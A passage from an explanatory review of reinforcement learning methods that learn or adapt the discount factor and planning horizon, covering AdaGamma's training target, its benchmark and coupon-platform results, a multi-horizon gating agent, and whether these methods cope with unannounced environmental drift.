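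Xiao and colleagues tested an agent that adapts its simulation horizon in a grid of four rooms. Its model was correct in three rooms and random in the fourth. The agent learned to avoid simulation in the fourth room, and it found the goal sooner than an agent without a model. An agent that always simulated five steps failed to learn. However, adapting the horizon gave no improvement in simulated control tasks when the agent had to learn the model at the same time. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of tracking a changing model's errors.

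Training the model on only the half of each batch with the smallest expected errors restored the advantage, but it could backfire in a drifting environment. The largest errors would tend to come from the parts of the environment that had just changed, so the agent would discard the data it most needed.

Neither method corrects the snapshot error. A perfect model of today's conditions would allow the cart's program a long horizon even if the office block were about to close.

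### Why training γ on prediction errors fails

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGamma*, give each state its own discount factor γ(s), which a small neural network chooses between 0.9 and 0.999. An obvious way to train this network is to minimise the square of the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γ(s)V(s′) − V(s)

But γ(s) is part of the target, r + γ(s)V(s′), so the network can reduce the error just by lowering γ(s), which makes the target depend less on V(s′).

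For example, suppose every step gives a reward of 1. The correct value is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999, and δ is zero in both cases, so minimising the error favours neither. But if value estimates are typically off by 1 per cent, the errors are about 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.999. Minimising the error then pushes γ to the lowest value available, whatever the task requires.

Wang and colleagues observed this in a simulated robot that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The network set γ to 0.9 in every state when it was trained only on squared temporal-difference errors. With extra penalties against extreme values, γ settled near 0.911 and barely varied between states. Measuring the error on held-out data did not prevent the collapse either. Xu and colleagues also use held-out data, but they measure the rewards the agent earns, which a lower γ doesn't automatically improve.

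AdaGamma instead compares two estimates of a state's value. One is the usual r + γ(s)V(s′). The other, G, is the discounted sum of the next five rewards and the estimated value of the state that follows them, with the same reference discount for all states. The network adjusts γ(s) to bring the first estimate closer to G, which it treats as fixed. If r is 1, V(s′) is 50 and G is 48, the best γ(s) is 0.94. Lowering it to 0.9 would give an estimate of 46 and increase the error.

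With this target, γ averaged 0.971 in the robot test and varied about fifteen times as much between states. But the robot's average reward was only slightly higher, at 27.2 compared with 26.4 after the collapse.

The target also limits what γ(s) can represent. If the value estimates are exact for the reference discount, r plus the discounted V(s′) equals G on average, so the best γ(s) is the reference discount in every state. Learned differences in γ(s) between states therefore come from disagreements between the one-step and five-step estimates. These differences may show where the agent's estimates are unreliable, but not how long the environment will stay the same.

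### How well does AdaGamma work?

Wang and colleagues added AdaGamma to two standard learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They compared it with the usual γ of 0.99 and with a range of other fixed values. The table shows average rewards over five runs. In the humanoid and ant tasks, a simulated robot has to learn to walk:

| Task and algorithm | γ = 0.99 | Best fixed γ tried | AdaGamma |
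|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding hazards, SAC | 27.8 | 28.0 | 28.3 |
| Avoiding hazards, PPO | 22.6 | 25.7 | 26.3 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 5,371 | 6,346 | 6,908 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 412 | 456 | 477 |
| Ant, SAC | 3,101 | 3,779 | 4,130 |
| Ant, PPO | 990 | 1,065 | 1,172 |

AdaGamma had the highest average in all six cases, but tuning a fixed γ gave more than half of the improvement in four of them. With SAC on the humanoid task, AdaGamma scored 29 per cent higher than γ = 0.99 and 9 per cent higher than the best fixed value. A simpler rule, which lowers γ in states where two value estimates disagree, scored 6,606 on that task. With SAC on the ant task, AdaGamma's results varied so much between runs that its advantage over the best fixed γ could be due to chance.

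JD Logistics also tested AdaGamma on its platform, where the agent chose which coupons to recommend. About a million users took part for four weeks, half with AdaGamma and half with standard SAC. AdaGamma led to more orders per user throughout, and Wang and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant. The two groups received almost the same overall level of price discounts, so larger discounts can't explain the extra orders.

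Customers' habits may well have changed during those four weeks, but both groups would have experienced the same changes. The test shows that AdaGamma did better under real conditions, but not whether it adapted to drift or simply made better use of its data. The test also didn't include SAC with a retuned fixed γ, and retuning accounted for much of the gain in the simulated tasks.

### Mixing several horizons

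Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, began by measuring how the best horizon depends on the task. In a foraging task, an agent had to collect 40 rewards on a grid. A horizon of 16 steps was best when the rewards lay in tight clusters, and 32 steps was best when they were more spread out. In a task with one distant goal, every horizon from 32 to 512 steps worked well. The third task had four rooms containing eight small rewards, worth 4 points in total, and a 36-point jackpot that disappeared after a time limit. A horizon of 128 steps was best there, though horizons as short as 32 steps were competitive.

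Their adaptive agent learns a separate table of action values Qᵢ for each of ten discount factors. A gating network gives each table a weight wᵢ(s), which depends on the state, and the weights add up to 1. The agent acts on the weighted average:

Q(s,a) = w₁(s)Q₁(s,a) + … + w₁₀(s)Q₁₀(s,a)

The gating network adjusts the weights to reduce the temporal-difference error of this average at γ = 1. The average is therefore trained to estimate the undiscounted total reward, whatever discount factors the separate tables use. When the reward plus the next value is higher than the current estimate, the network shifts weight towards the tables with higher estimates.

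Samiei and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, the weight moves to the horizon that earns the most reward. One condition is that this horizon also has the smallest undiscounted error, which isn't always true. If a table's values are exact for its own discount factor γᵢ, its error at γ = 1 is (1−γᵢ)V(s′). Suppose the only reward is 40 points, 100 steps away. The error is about 0.13 for γᵢ = 0.984 and practically zero for γᵢ = 0.5, because with such a short horizon the predicted value is almost zero, and no reward has arrived yet. Just before the reward, the errors are 0.64 and 20. The longer horizon therefore has the smaller error close to the reward, but far away the error can be smaller for a horizon that is too short to take the reward into account.

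### The three-task switching test

Samiei and colleagues then gave the agent the foraging, goal and four-room tasks in turn, for 4,000 episodes each, and repeated this with ten random seeds. The agent adapted to every task and earned between 36 and 40 points per episode. With every seed, it learned to collect the jackpot in the four rooms, but it often missed some of the small rewards. The jackpot alone is worth 36 points, so a score in that range doesn't show that the agent found the best horizon.

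The weights are more direct evidence. They went mostly to horizons that had worked well in the foraging task, and did the same in the goal task for eight of the ten seeds. Of the nine seeds the paper accounts for in the four rooms, four settled on horizons between 32 and 128 steps, and five gave more weight to horizons that had performed worse. The agent still collected the jackpot with those five seeds, in some cases while favoring a horizon that had failed when used alone. Its success must therefore have come partly from something other than picking the right γ.

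The test also didn't require the agent to change its horizon much. A fixed horizon of 32 steps was among the best in the first two tasks and competitive in the third.

Most importantly, the agent did not have to detect the changes. At each switch, Samiei and colleagues reset its exploration rate so that it acted entirely at random, then gradually reduced the randomness. They also reset the learning rate to a value they had tuned for the new task. The learning rate had fallen to roughly 0.0001 by the end of the foraging task, and they raised it to 0.1 for the start of the goal task. Without these resets, the agent would have started the goal task with a learning rate about a thousand times lower and would rarely have tried new actions.

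### What if nobody announces the change?

The table shows what changed in each test of a learned or adaptive horizon:

| Test | What changed | Did the agent get a signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Badia and colleagues | Only the agent's own policy and estimates | No change to signal |
| Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues | Transition probabilities, with each new task | Yes, along with new samples |
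| Samiei and colleagues | The task, twice | Yes, through the resets |
| Wang and colleagues, coupon test | Possibly customers' habits, by an unknown amount | No |

Salvador's hazard-estimating agent did face an unannounced change, but only in the hazard itself.

Other researchers have studied unannounced or continuous change without letting the agent learn γ. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) notes that earlier work on continual learning typically uses separate tasks with abrupt changes. It lets the transition probabilities drift smoothly instead, but uses one γ throughout. *Tracking Drift* (2026) measures drift and adjusts how much the agent explores, not how far ahead it looks. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) includes an experiment in a simple non-stationary environment, where a neural network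 learns what the agent should predict but receives γ as an input instead of choosing it. Chen and Allen set their time-varying γ by hand.

Any agent that learns its horizon from results also has to wait for them. The cart's takings won't show whether moving to the new pitch was worthwhile until at least sixty days have passed, and the program would need several trials to distinguish a good horizon from good luck. If the office block closes on day 40, the program will have learned only that moving was a mistake under conditions that no longer hold.
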